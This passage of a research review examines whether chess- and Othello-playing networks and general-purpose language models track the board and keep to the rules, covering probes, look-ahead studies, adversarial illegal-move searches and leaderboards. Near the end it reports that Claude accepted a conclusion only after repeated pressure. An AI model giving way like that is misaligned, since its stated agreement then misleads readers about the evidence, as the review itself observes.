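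Copying the third move's destination square, h4 in this example, had an effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%. A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

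Some of Leela's attention heads, the units that move information between squares, each follow the moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, the correct first move became much less likely in most puzzles. A knight head applies the same movement pattern across the board, unlike the Othello neuron that works only for a4. But the table of reachable squares in the input may have made such general heads easier to learn.

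The study doesn't describe a complete algorithm, and it used positions chosen because looking ahead was likely to matter. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network processes information about moves up to seven ahead and about more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

Even where the look-ahead works, a learned preference for safer play sometimes overrides it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different one. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but late layers shifted the choice toward safer moves, often replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move. Steering the activations away from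 safer play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar mixture in a newer version of Leela, which combined the relevant facts about an attack but was also affected by an irrelevant one. They used sparse features to approximate the network's computations as well as its activations. In one position, White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave that move only 28.8% of the probability. One feature marked the squares that Black's rook defended, which didn't include h7. When Lin and colleagues added the feature to h7, the mating move's probability fell to 9.3%, as it should if the rook guarded that square. But removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the move's probability to 91.7%.

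Lin and colleagues also found that the features behind different moves were largely separate. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by an average of 7%. This doesn't necessarily mean the network's knowledge is fragmented, since different moves involve different tactical considerations. *Chessformer* (2026) likewise reports that another chess network, MAIA-3, has features for forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved.

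### A usable board made of fragments

These findings suggest a middle position, in which a network assembles a single, usable board from many partial rules. Researchers describe Othello-GPT in opposite terms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats it as a clear case of an internal model of the game, while Balogh and Jelasity cite the bag-of-heuristics study as evidence that its world model is fragmented. Both descriptions fit a network that has a single model of the board but computes it in a fragmented way.

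Finding local rules in a model is weaker evidence against a general procedure than it seems. A transformer can't easily update the previous board, because the finished board for one move appears only in later layers, which the early layers processing the next move can't access. It has to build each board from partly processed information about all the moves, and rules that are usually right help with this. An ordinary program that checks every line from every square would also look like hundreds of unrelated local checks if a computer ran them all at once, but it is a single procedure because a short description generates all the checks and covers every case.

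Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general form of Marcus's claim, because its rules feed into one representation of the board that later layers use. But the middle position supports his narrower complaint that such models aren't robust, since the a4 rule wouldn't help on a line for which the network had learned no rule. These findings don't settle what happens in general-purpose models.

A network's errors could help show whether it uses many heuristics or a general model. Cao and colleagues found that the probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. If misfiring local rules cause these errors, they should cluster around particular squares and arrangements, and mirror images of the same position should produce different errors. An imprecise general procedure should make about the same errors in every mirror image.

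A more decisive experiment would remove nearly all training games with a capture along the line from a4 to d4, but keep captures on every other line. A network with a general rule for captures should need only a few examples to handle that line, while one that learns each line separately should need about as many as it needed for the others. Removing every example would be less fair, because the games would then fit a version of Othello in which captures never happen along that line.

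## Rule tests on models trained only on game records

Researchers can also test a model without looking inside it, by checking whether its moves are legal. A network that represents the board using many local rules may play legally until a game reaches a position those rules don't cover, so the result depends on which games the tester chooses. Several models that almost always play legally in ordinary games make illegal moves after a random opening, or against a program that steers the game towards their weak points.

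### What a legal next move leaves out

The usual score is the share of a model's moves that are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified Connect Four to show how this score can mislead. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that represents nothing about the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

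Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has captured the rules if and only if it correctly judges whether each possible next move is legal after every legal sequence. But a model that is right almost every time may still be far from capturing the rules.

Chess has the same gap. After both 1.e4 e5 and 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8, the pieces stand on the same squares, it is White's turn, and the legal next moves are identical, because White's bishop and knight still block castling on the king's side. Once White moves that knight and bishop out of the way, castling is legal in the shorter game but illegal in the longer one. Telling the two positions apart therefore takes at least five single moves, counting both sides, and a test of the next move alone can't show whether a model has kept track of the king. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that some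 continuation separates any two different states, but it may be a long one.

### Two move orders, one position

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their *compression* test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. For example, 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 and 1.c4 e6 2.d4 Nf6 reach the same position, so they allow the same moves from then on. The fifty-move counter differs by one, which doesn't matter here. A program samples 30 continuations from the model after one order, using only moves the model gives a probability above 1%. It then checks whether each of those moves also stays above 1% after the other order. If any move in any continuation doesn't, the model fails on that pair.

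The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states, like the two games with the kings, and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one sequence but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after the one sequence but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's predictions that match real differences in which continuations are legal.

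They applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT and to new networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route lists a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east", and the network predicts the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variations in street length to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

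| Training data | Compression (%) | Distinction precision (%) | Distinction recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0 | 65 | 27 |
| Othello, random games | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Taxi, varied shortest routes | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 |

All three taxi networks passed the older tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly 100% of their next turns were possible, and linear probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The network trained on random walks scored 100% for compression when tested only one turn ahead, but 50% when tested on full continuations.

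Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by this network's routes. It had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. As a check, they drew another map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore not just occasional slips in using a correct map.

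The compression score is less reliable when the data come from human players. Players who open with 1.c4 may prefer different plans from those who open with 1.d4, so a good predictor of human moves should give somewhat different probabilities after the two move orders, even when they reach the same position. If a rare move gets 1.2% after one order and 0.8% after the other, the model fails on that pair even if it represents the same board both times. The championship model's score of zero may therefore understate how consistently it represents the board. Random games don't have this problem, because their move order doesn't reflect players' preferences.

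A test with detours, which doesn't depend on the 1% threshold, gives a similar result. Vafa and colleagues let each Othello model play out games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both models produced only legal games. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, the championship model's share of fully legal games fell to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 5%. An Othello game has about 60 moves, so at 1% fewer than half of the games contained a replacement. The model trained on random games kept at least 97% of its games legal at every rate up to 50%. It was also trained on far more games, so the difference could come from the kind of game, the number of games, or both.

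Vafa and colleagues also adapted the tests to general-purpose models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further clues after both in only 21% of cases.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity tested 24 chess models, each with 86 million parameters, for soundness, meaning that a model never makes an illegal move. They wrote programs that try to force the models to make one.

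The models cover every combination of six training sets and four training objectives. Three sets hold random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others hold 500,000 high-quality games from a public database, 8 million games that Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen had used. The four objectives are:

- ordinary next-token prediction
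- the legal-move target, which spreads the probability equally over all legal squares
- next-token prediction with a board probe trained alongside the model
- the legal-move target with the same kind of probe

The models trained on the largest set of each kind of game (10 million random games, the Stockfish games and the Lichess games) made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on unseen test games, so by the usual measure they had learned the rules.

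Each attack starts with five moves by each side, taken from a training game. A program then plays White against the model, which always chooses its most probable move. The attack succeeds if the model breaks the rules. Balogh and Jelasity tested five ways of choosing White's moves, playing 1,000 games with each against every model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against two models trained by next-token prediction.

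| How the program chooses White's move | 10 million random games (%) | Lichess games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3 | 10.7 |
| The legal move the model finds most probable | 17.2 | 28.7 |
| The legal move the model finds least probable | 51.6 | about 7 |
| The move after which a probe misreads the board most | 54.1 | about 6 |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most probable | 97.2 | 38–39 |

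The last attack looks one move ahead. After a game s, it chooses the legal move a that gives the largest value of

max M(b | s, a), over all replies b that are illegal after a

Suppose the model would give an illegal king move a probability of 3% after one White move and 20% after another. The program plays the second move, then repeats the search on its next turn. This method requires the model's probabilities and a program that knows the rules, so no ordinary opponent could play this way.

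These percentages are per game, whereas the legal-move rate is per move. The Lichess model made legal moves 99.85% of the time on test games. If its errors were spread evenly, it would make at least one illegal move in about 7% of games in which it played 50 moves. A success rate of more than 38% means that the errors cluster in certain kinds of position that the search can reach.

An attack also counts as successful if the model outputs the end-of-game marker too early. Early endings account for slightly more than half of the search's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games. Those training games all ended according to the rules, so an early ending is a real mistake. It is weaker evidence of a mistake for the Lichess model, because about 70% of that model's training games stopped early, usually after a blunder. When White played the moves that the Lichess model found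 most probable, the model made an illegal move in 3.0% of games and ended the game too early in 21.2%. Many of those early endings may imitate players who resign.

But resignations can't explain all the trouble models have predicting when games end. Balogh and Jelasity checked games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, and counted a model as correct only if it predicted the end after the final move and nowhere earlier. The next-token model trained on Stockfish games, none of which ended in resignation, was correct 25% of the time, and the one trained on 10 million random games was correct 68% of the time.

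Among illegal moves, one of the most common errors was choosing a piece that had no legal move, for example because moving it would expose the king or fail to answer a check. Another common group included jumping over pieces, castling illegally and putting the king next to the enemy king. The search for illegal replies produced more of these errors than the other attacks did. They could occur because the model tracked the position incorrectly or because it misapplied a rule to a position it had tracked correctly. Only attempts to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece clearly point to incorrect tracking.

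Larger training sets made the models harder to defeat, whatever the objective. The result also held for 24 more networks with a different architecture, LLaMA. Among these, the search succeeded against the Lichess next-token model in 65.9% of games.

### Random openings and very long games

The Lichess model looked much sounder than the one trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected this was because the Lichess model puts most of its probability on a few sensible moves, which lead back to familiar positions. To test this, they replaced the openings from training games with random legal openings that weren't in the training set. The table shows the share of games in which the Lichess model then failed.

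| White's play after the opening | Training opening, 10 moves (%) | Random, 20 moves (%) | Random, 40 moves (%) | Random, 60 moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Search for illegal replies | 38–39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |

The openings differ in both length and familiarity, and a longer record gives a model more to track. The largest rise for the search comes with the first random opening, which is only ten single moves longer than the familiar one, so unfamiliar positions are a likelier cause of that rise than length. The later rises probably have both causes. This fits the idea that the model relies partly on patterns in human play.

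The search still led the model trained on 10 million random games to make illegal moves in 44.5% of games, not counting wrong endings. Othello-GPT did almost perfectly in the detour test after training on random games, but Othello has simpler rules, and Othello-GPT's training set was twice as large.

Many models also became unreliable as soon as a game went past 150 single moves, a length no training game exceeded. The drop in reliability was sharpest for models trained on large sets with the legal-move target. One of these, trained on the Lichess positions, failed in 91.4% of games against random play, but the games lasted about 132 single moves on average after the ten-move opening. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models don't use an abstract board independent of the game's length.

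Part of this collapse has a simpler explanation. The GPT-2 models learn a separate list of numbers for each place in the text, and the lists for places after the longest training game are never trained. A model could therefore represent the board perfectly on move 149 and still produce nonsense on move 151. The LLaMA design doesn't need a separate list for each place, and some of those networks did make legal moves beyond the limit. They still failed more often around move 150, so the GPT-2 design doesn't explain the whole collapse, but the collapse is weak evidence about how a model represents chess.

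### Whether the probed board affects the move

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board position a probe decodes from a model has little to do with the move the model chooses. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of each model. For the Lichess next-token model, the probe labelled 97% of squares correctly, or 92% counting only squares that held a piece or that the probe wrongly labelled as holding one.

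The first piece of evidence comes from the attack in which White plays to make the probe misread the board as badly as possible. The attack did raise the probe's error rate. If the model chose its moves using the board the probe reads, it should then have broken the rules more often, but the attack was less effective than random play at making the Lichess model do so.

They also examined the illegal moves that this attack produced. If a model misread the board but applied the rules correctly, its moves would be legal on the board as it misread it. For the Lichess next-token model, only 19.3% of the illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe read. When the experimenters trained the probe alongside this model, the figure was 2.3%. It was higher for models trained on small sets, reaching 57.5% in one case.

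The other evidence comes from gradients. Balogh and Jelasity computed two gradients for the last layer's 768 activations, one for the loss on the next move and one for the probe's loss on the board. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise that loss fastest. They then measured the cosine distance between the two, which is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. Its average for each of the 24 models was between 0.966 and 1.000. Changing the last layer's activations to improve the board reading would therefore do almost nothing for the move prediction.

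This appears to contradict Karvonen's interventions, which changed the moves of a model trained on the same Lichess games by deleting a piece from its internal board. But Karvonen edited several layers, including middle ones, while Balogh and Jelasity examined only the last layer. By that point, the network may already have used the board to choose a move, so whatever is left of the board in the activations would no longer affect that choice.

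Chawla and colleagues found a similar difference between layers in their networks trained on two versions of Othello. When they converted the activations from one set of symbols to the other in any of the first seven layers, the network still predicted moves almost as well as usual. In the eighth and last layer, the same conversion worked for the first move and then got worse as the game went on. They attribute this to the last-layer edit coming too late to redirect the computation that produced those activations.

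The gradients are therefore compatible with a board that guides the move in earlier layers, but the illegal moves are harder to reconcile with one. A model that makes an illegal move while its last layer contains an almost perfect board must have failed to use information that was somewhere in the network. The middle layers may have contained a wrong board that later layers corrected too late to affect the move, or the model may have had the right board but derived the wrong move from it. Probes on the middle layers during successful attacks could distinguish the two, but Balogh and Jelasity didn't include them.

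Training the probe alongside the model is another way to test whether a clearer internal representation of the board helps. This joint training raised the probe's accuracy to almost 100% on the large training sets. Balogh and Jelasity report a negligible effect on soundness, which fits their results for familiar openings, but their results after random openings suggest a modest benefit. After 60 random opening moves, the Lichess model's failure rate against random play was 49.5% without joint training and 34.3% with it. Under the search for illegal replies, the rates were 86.4% and 79.7%. These figures compare one trained model with another, so some of the gap may be chance.

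### Networks trained to output the board

In Walker and Lyons' benchmark, the network's only task is to give the board state after every move. The largest versions of the four networks have 35 to 43 million parameters. One is a transformer, and the other three are recurrent networks, which carry a stored state from move to move. The table shows how often each gave the entire board state correctly.

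| Largest network | Human games (%) | Random games of equal length (%) | Full-length random games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

About 23% of the test positions from human games also occurred in the training data, but the networks were right at least 99.93% of the time on the rest, so memorised positions don't explain the high scores on human games. The lower scores on random games aren't due to unfamiliar symbols, because the training games and the random games contain the same 1,968 moves in UCI notation.

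A small error rate per move adds up over a game. The transformer gave every state correctly in 99.6% of the human games but in only 76.6% of random games of the same lengths. Full-length random games are much harder, averaging 328 single moves against 69 in the human games. Some of the drop on these longer games comes from errors in the move counters, not the pieces. Gated DeltaNet had all 64 squares right 87% of the time but both move counters right only 66%.

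Network design mattered most at small sizes. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer gave the full state correctly 39% of the time on random games of equal length, compared with 75% to 88% for the recurrent networks. Merrill and colleagues' theory would suggest a difference in this direction. But at the largest size, the transformer did slightly better than SLiCE, so its fixed number of layers was no great handicap at these game lengths.

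The networks were trained on the correct board after every move, so the benchmark tests which architectures can learn to track a game when given the correct positions during training. Success doesn't show that a model would learn to track the game from text alone.

The failures on random games are more relevant to that question. Game records without the boards give a network less direct evidence about how each move changes the position, so there is little reason to expect next-token training on human games to teach it to track strange positions perfectly.

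### Unusual positions with the board in view

Other tests give the network the current position, so it does not have to track the position from the moves. They test whether the network can apply the rules to positions unlike its training data. These tests often use Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, so that memorised openings help little.

In a discouraging early result, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer with 9 million parameters was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz games on Lichess but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. The gap of about 500 points is only a rough guide because Lichess rates the variant separately. It also measures the network's playing strength, not whether it broke the rules.

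Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) provide the best evidence for real rule learning in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 525 million FEN positions, each paired with Stockfish's top move. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions are legal because pawns can promote.

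| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Other positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Other positions with bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

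The network played very badly on the crowded boards in the last row, yet nine out of ten of its moves were legal. Nothing restricted its output to legal moves. In complete games of Chess960, 99.4% of its moves were legal, and in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 96.0% were. A network that had only stored familiar positions and their best moves couldn't do this. It must have learned something about how each piece moves that carries over to new arrangements.

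The Chess960 starting positions are weaker evidence than they look, because a pawn can always advance one or two squares on the first move, wherever the pieces behind it stand. Mészáros and colleagues report that the network moved a pawn in 851 of the 959 positions. About 34 of the other 108 answers were illegal, or almost a third. The complete games are a better test because the network has to move the shuffled pieces.

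The network's errors in the unfamiliar puzzles all involved pins, where a piece can't move because it shields its own king. It moved a pinned piece illegally in only 4 of the 342 puzzles that contained one. These errors resemble o3's illegal pawn capture, which also overlooked a line of attack on the king. They are also consistent with the network having learned many separate local rules. A rule such as "a knight on c3 can go to d5 unless a piece of its own colour is there" works however many knights are on the board, but to recognise a pin the network must combine the positions of at least three pieces. The results are therefore strong evidence against memorised positions, but much weaker evidence against a large set of heuristics.

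*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from three small networks that also read the position. All three have the same 25-million-parameter design and were tested on puzzles in which one side can force checkmate. The network trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time. The one trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish did so 28.3% of the time, and the one trained on both sets 99.5%. Tang takes this to suggest that legal play depends mainly on the kind of positions in the training data. But the puzzle set was about 244 times as large as the Stockfish set, and a network trained on so few examples might have failed on positions of any kind.

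Tang's stronger argument is that a high score on chess puzzles is poor evidence of a broader understanding of the game. The small network trained on both sets had learned only which move goes with which position, yet it found a correct move in 84.6% of the puzzle positions. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained further on chess games and writing about chess, found one in 27.9%.

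Balogh and Jelasity count the games in which a model fails, while Mészáros and colleagues count illegal moves, which makes Balogh and Jelasity's results seem much worse. After 60 random opening moves, the Lichess model failed in about half of its games against random play. If it made some 45 moves in each game before reaching the 150-move limit, its error rate was roughly 1.5% per move. Mészáros and colleagues' network, which was given the board position, made illegal moves about 0.6% of the time in Chess960 and 4% of the time in Horde. The per-move error rates are of the same order, even though only the Lichess model had to track the pieces. Mészáros and colleagues also never used an opponent that searches for illegal replies, and such an opponent might have found many more errors in their network too.

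## Whether general-purpose models keep to the rules in play

A network trained only on chess takes its input in one fixed form, but someone testing Claude, GPT or Gemini can choose how much help the prompt gives. It may contain only the moves so far. It may also show the current position, usually as a FEN line, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the moves. Some testers also list the legal moves, so the model only has to choose one and copy it. An illegal move points to a different fault in each case. Most published results come from tests that show the board, so they are better evidence of whether models apply the rules than of whether they can keep track of a game.

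### A 2023 model that outplayed its successors

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which completes a text instead of holding a conversation. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explained that machine learning programs had until then played well only if their designers gave them information about the board, the pieces and the aim of the game. The new model had learned from text, and it played well when given only the moves of a game in Portable Game Notation (PGN). GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model for conversation, made illegal moves.

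The contrast still shows on a public leaderboard where language models play chess programs and one another. Each model receives the position as FEN and as a text diagram, along with the moves so far. The ratings approximate those of the website Lichess but have no lower limit. In late 2026, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still the highest-rated model that doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

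| Model, answering without reasoning | Released | Legal at first attempt (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 99.6 | 1643 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | November 2022 | 47.8 | −500 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 83.5 | −53 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 95.2 | 292 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 97.5 | 645 |

A program that picks legal moves at random is rated 400 on this scale, above GPT-4, partly because it never loses a game by breaking the rules.

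General ability can't explain the results in the table, since GPT-4 was better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at most other things. Training data can't fully explain them either. Willison attributes OpenAI's early lead over other companies in chess to the strong players' games in GPT-4's training data, but GPT-4 still played badly in conversation.

The other explanation is the prompt. A completion model can continue a game record, while a chat model has to answer a request about one. The blogger Dynomight tested this in November 2024 by giving GPT-4o three worked examples and telling it to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own. GPT-4o then played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Dynomight also tried finetuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing. As in the earlier experiment with ChatGPT-3.5, a different prompt brought out an ability the model already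 had.

*ChessArena* attributes the early GPT-3.5 result to memorised patterns. Memorised games can't explain it, because the leaderboard's 99.6% figure comes from 118 complete games, and few games follow a known sequence of moves for long. General habits of play might explain more of it, especially since the leaderboard shows the model the board.

### Illegal moves with the board in view

In 2024, most chat models could not play a proper game of chess even with a lot of help. Maxim Saplin, a programmer, had them play Black against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could ask for a diagram of the board and a list of the legal moves. At first, no model won a single game. In games between two random players, White won about one in ten. Some models named illegal moves after receiving the list, an error not caused by losing track of the pieces. Others followed the rules but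 reached the 200-move limit without giving checkmate.

The search company Kagi ran a simpler test, *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024). It gave each model the same 1,000 positions in text form, without a list of legal moves. GPT-4o answered with an illegal move in 12.7% of them. Legal moves are harder to find in puzzles than in ordinary positions, since many puzzles involve checks and pins, which rule out moves that would otherwise be legal. According to the project's page, the benchmark may also need refinement. Still, each prompt included the whole position, so GPT-4o must have misread the board or misapplied the rules.

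A test in *ChessArena* separates these two faults. The experimenters showed models 200 boards and asked which piece stood on a certain square and where it could legally go. GPT-4.1 named the piece correctly 98.0% of the time. Of the moves it listed, 89.3% were legal, and it found 92.1% of the legal ones. But when the experimenters asked it to choose a move in 1,000 positions, only 71.6% of its choices were legal. GPT-4.1 could read the board quite well, and most of its trouble came in choosing a move. The two tasks differ in difficulty, though, because some of the squares in the first were empty or held a piece of the wrong colour, so the correct answer was that there were no legal moves.

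These results support one part of Marcus's complaint, which he illustrated with a model that explained how a queen moves and then broke the rule. GPT-4.1 usually identified the pieces correctly but still often chose an illegal move. The results don't show whether it had learned the rules as disconnected facts, because a model can also have a general procedure and apply it unreliably.

### Reasoning models

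Results improved in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models in a later version of Saplin's set-up, with 30 games each against the random player. The models could still request the board and the legal moves, but they received no record of earlier moves. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all of its games.

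Models rarely lost by checkmate, as one would expect against an opponent that moved at random. Most losses came from what Kolasani and colleagues call instruction-following errors, which include naming illegal moves, asking for actions that don't exist and using up ten turns of conversation without moving. Such errors ended 71.9% of games for models without reasoning and 24.4% for those with it. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, lost 60% of its games this way. A model could lose like this without ever proposing an illegal move, so these percentages aren't illegal-move rates.

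Removing the list of legal moves had opposite effects on two models. Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player, with a draw counted as half a win, fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. Each setting had 30 games, so o4-mini's gain amounts to four extra wins and could be chance. But o4-mini scored 96.7% when the prompt gave both the board and the legal moves from the start and the only action left was to make a move. Having to ask for information caused some of the failures, so poor results in a test like this don't all show a poor grasp of chess.

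Against a chess engine whose skill levels correspond to chess.com ratings, o3 at low effort achieved a rating of about 758. That is slightly above average on the site and far below master level.

*ChessArena* tested 13 models in more than 800 games, usually showing them the board and often listing the legal moves. None of the models could beat Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates amateur players. Some finished below a player that moved at random, mostly because they forfeited games by giving illegal moves or answers in the wrong format.

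### What ratings and retries hide

Google's Kaggle Game Arena gives each model the FEN line and the full record of moves, but no list of legal moves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models available in February 2026, with each pair playing 40 games. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1297. GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* points to familiar chess ideas, such as piece mobility, in the Gemini models' written reasoning. Their use of these ideas helps explain their strength, but a model can discuss mobility sensibly and still be wrong about where a piece stands.

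These ratings use yet another scale. With o3, which played in all four competitions, it is easy to see how little the numbers have in common:

| Competition | What o3 received | o3's rating | What fixes the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess (low effort) | Board and legal moves on request | 758 | An engine with chess.com ratings |
| ChessArena | Board and the last ten moves | 1948 | New players start at 1500 |
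| Game Arena | Board and all moves | 1009 | The weakest model has 0 |
| Public leaderboard | Board and all moves | 1334 | Programs with Lichess ratings |

Maia-1100's ratings also differ widely, at 2220 in ChessArena and about 1600 on Lichess.

The competitions also treat illegal moves differently. In Game Arena, a model that makes one is told only that the move is invalid and may try three more times. It loses the game if all four attempts fail. If a model's attempts were legal 90% of the time, independently of one another, nearly 99% of its 40-move games would include an illegal attempt, but only about 0.4% would include four in a row. Real failures are less independent, because a model that has overlooked a pin may overlook it again. Still, completing a game with retries allowed doesn't show that the model kept to the rules unaided. The Spectator reported that most games at a tournament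 of language models in August 2025 ended in checkmate and the rest in disqualification for illegal moves.

Puzzle scores, by contrast, can make models look worse at the rules than they are. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives models 100 new positions as FEN lines. Each position comes from a game that began with six random moves by each side, and each has a single best move. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, no leading model solved 40% of the puzzles. Epoch AI released a revised version in October 2026 and reran every model it could, and the scores were broadly similar.

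Five human players also tried 20 puzzles each. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, and the models' average score on them was 5.4 percentage points lower. Most of the humans' wrong answers were presumably legal moves. The same may be true of the models, but the benchmark measures how well a model plays when it can see the board and doesn't count illegal moves separately.

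### Legal moves in late 2026

By late 2026, the best general-purpose models rarely made an illegal move when shown the board. The table gives figures from the public leaderboard. Its last column estimates how many games would contain at least one attempt at an illegal move if the model made 40 moves in each.

| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Legal at first attempt (%) | Rating | 40-move games with an illegal attempt (%) |
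|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 13 | 99.8 | 2243 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 60 | 99.5 | 2037 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 61 | 99.5 | 1996 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 11 | 98.2 | 1867 | 52 |
| o3 | 27 | 99.2 | 1334 | 27 |

The estimate comes from a short formula. If each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in n moves is

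1 − pⁿ

If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were independent, with a 0.2% chance of an illegal move each turn, it would make at least one in about 8% of games where it plays 40 moves (1 − 0.998⁴⁰). Its errors probably cluster in difficult games, as they do in models trained on game transcripts. The same number of errors would then fall in fewer games, so the true share would be below 8%.

A bigger problem is the small number of games. If Gemini 4 Carbon made about 40 moves in each of its 13 games, it made about 520 in total, and a legal-move rate of 99.8% means one was illegal. One error in 520 moves is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 98.9% to almost 100%. At 98.9%, more than a third of 40-move games would contain an illegal attempt. The rating is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2038 to 2449.

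The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are more reliable because they come from about 60 games each. Both models are also rated far above Maia-1100, which has a rating of 1628 on the same scale, so ChessArena's finding that no language model could beat Maia-1100 is out of date.

Few of these illegal attempts lead to a loss, because the leaderboard allows one retry before an illegal move counts as a loss. A model that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time would make a second illegal move in only about 0.3% of 40-move games.

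### Why another benchmark looked so much worse

In mid-2026, another benchmark seemed to contradict this picture. ChessBench.ai, by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, scored models on "coherence", and several leading ones did poorly. The scores appear in *ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Anthropic's model Claude that a blogger named jonathan published with *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026). Claude concluded that leading models can't maintain an adequate internal board. However, jonathan reports that Claude resisted this claim at first and agreed after repeated pressure, so its agreement adds nothing to the evidence, though the scores are still informative.

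Coherence is the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games in which it never attempts an illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, so it attempted illegal moves in at most 8.5% of its games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, so it attempted them in at most 19%.

The leaderboard counts moves, and most of the apparent gap disappears once both results use the same unit. If a model has a legal-move rate of p, makes 40 moves in a game, and its errors are independent, its coherence is p × p⁴⁰, or p⁴¹. The legal-move rate is then the 41st root of the coherence score.

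| Model | ChessBench coherence | Implied legal-move rate (%) | Leaderboard's legal-move rate, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 99.7 | 96.8–98.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 99.5 | 99.5–99.7 |
| o3 | 0.716 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

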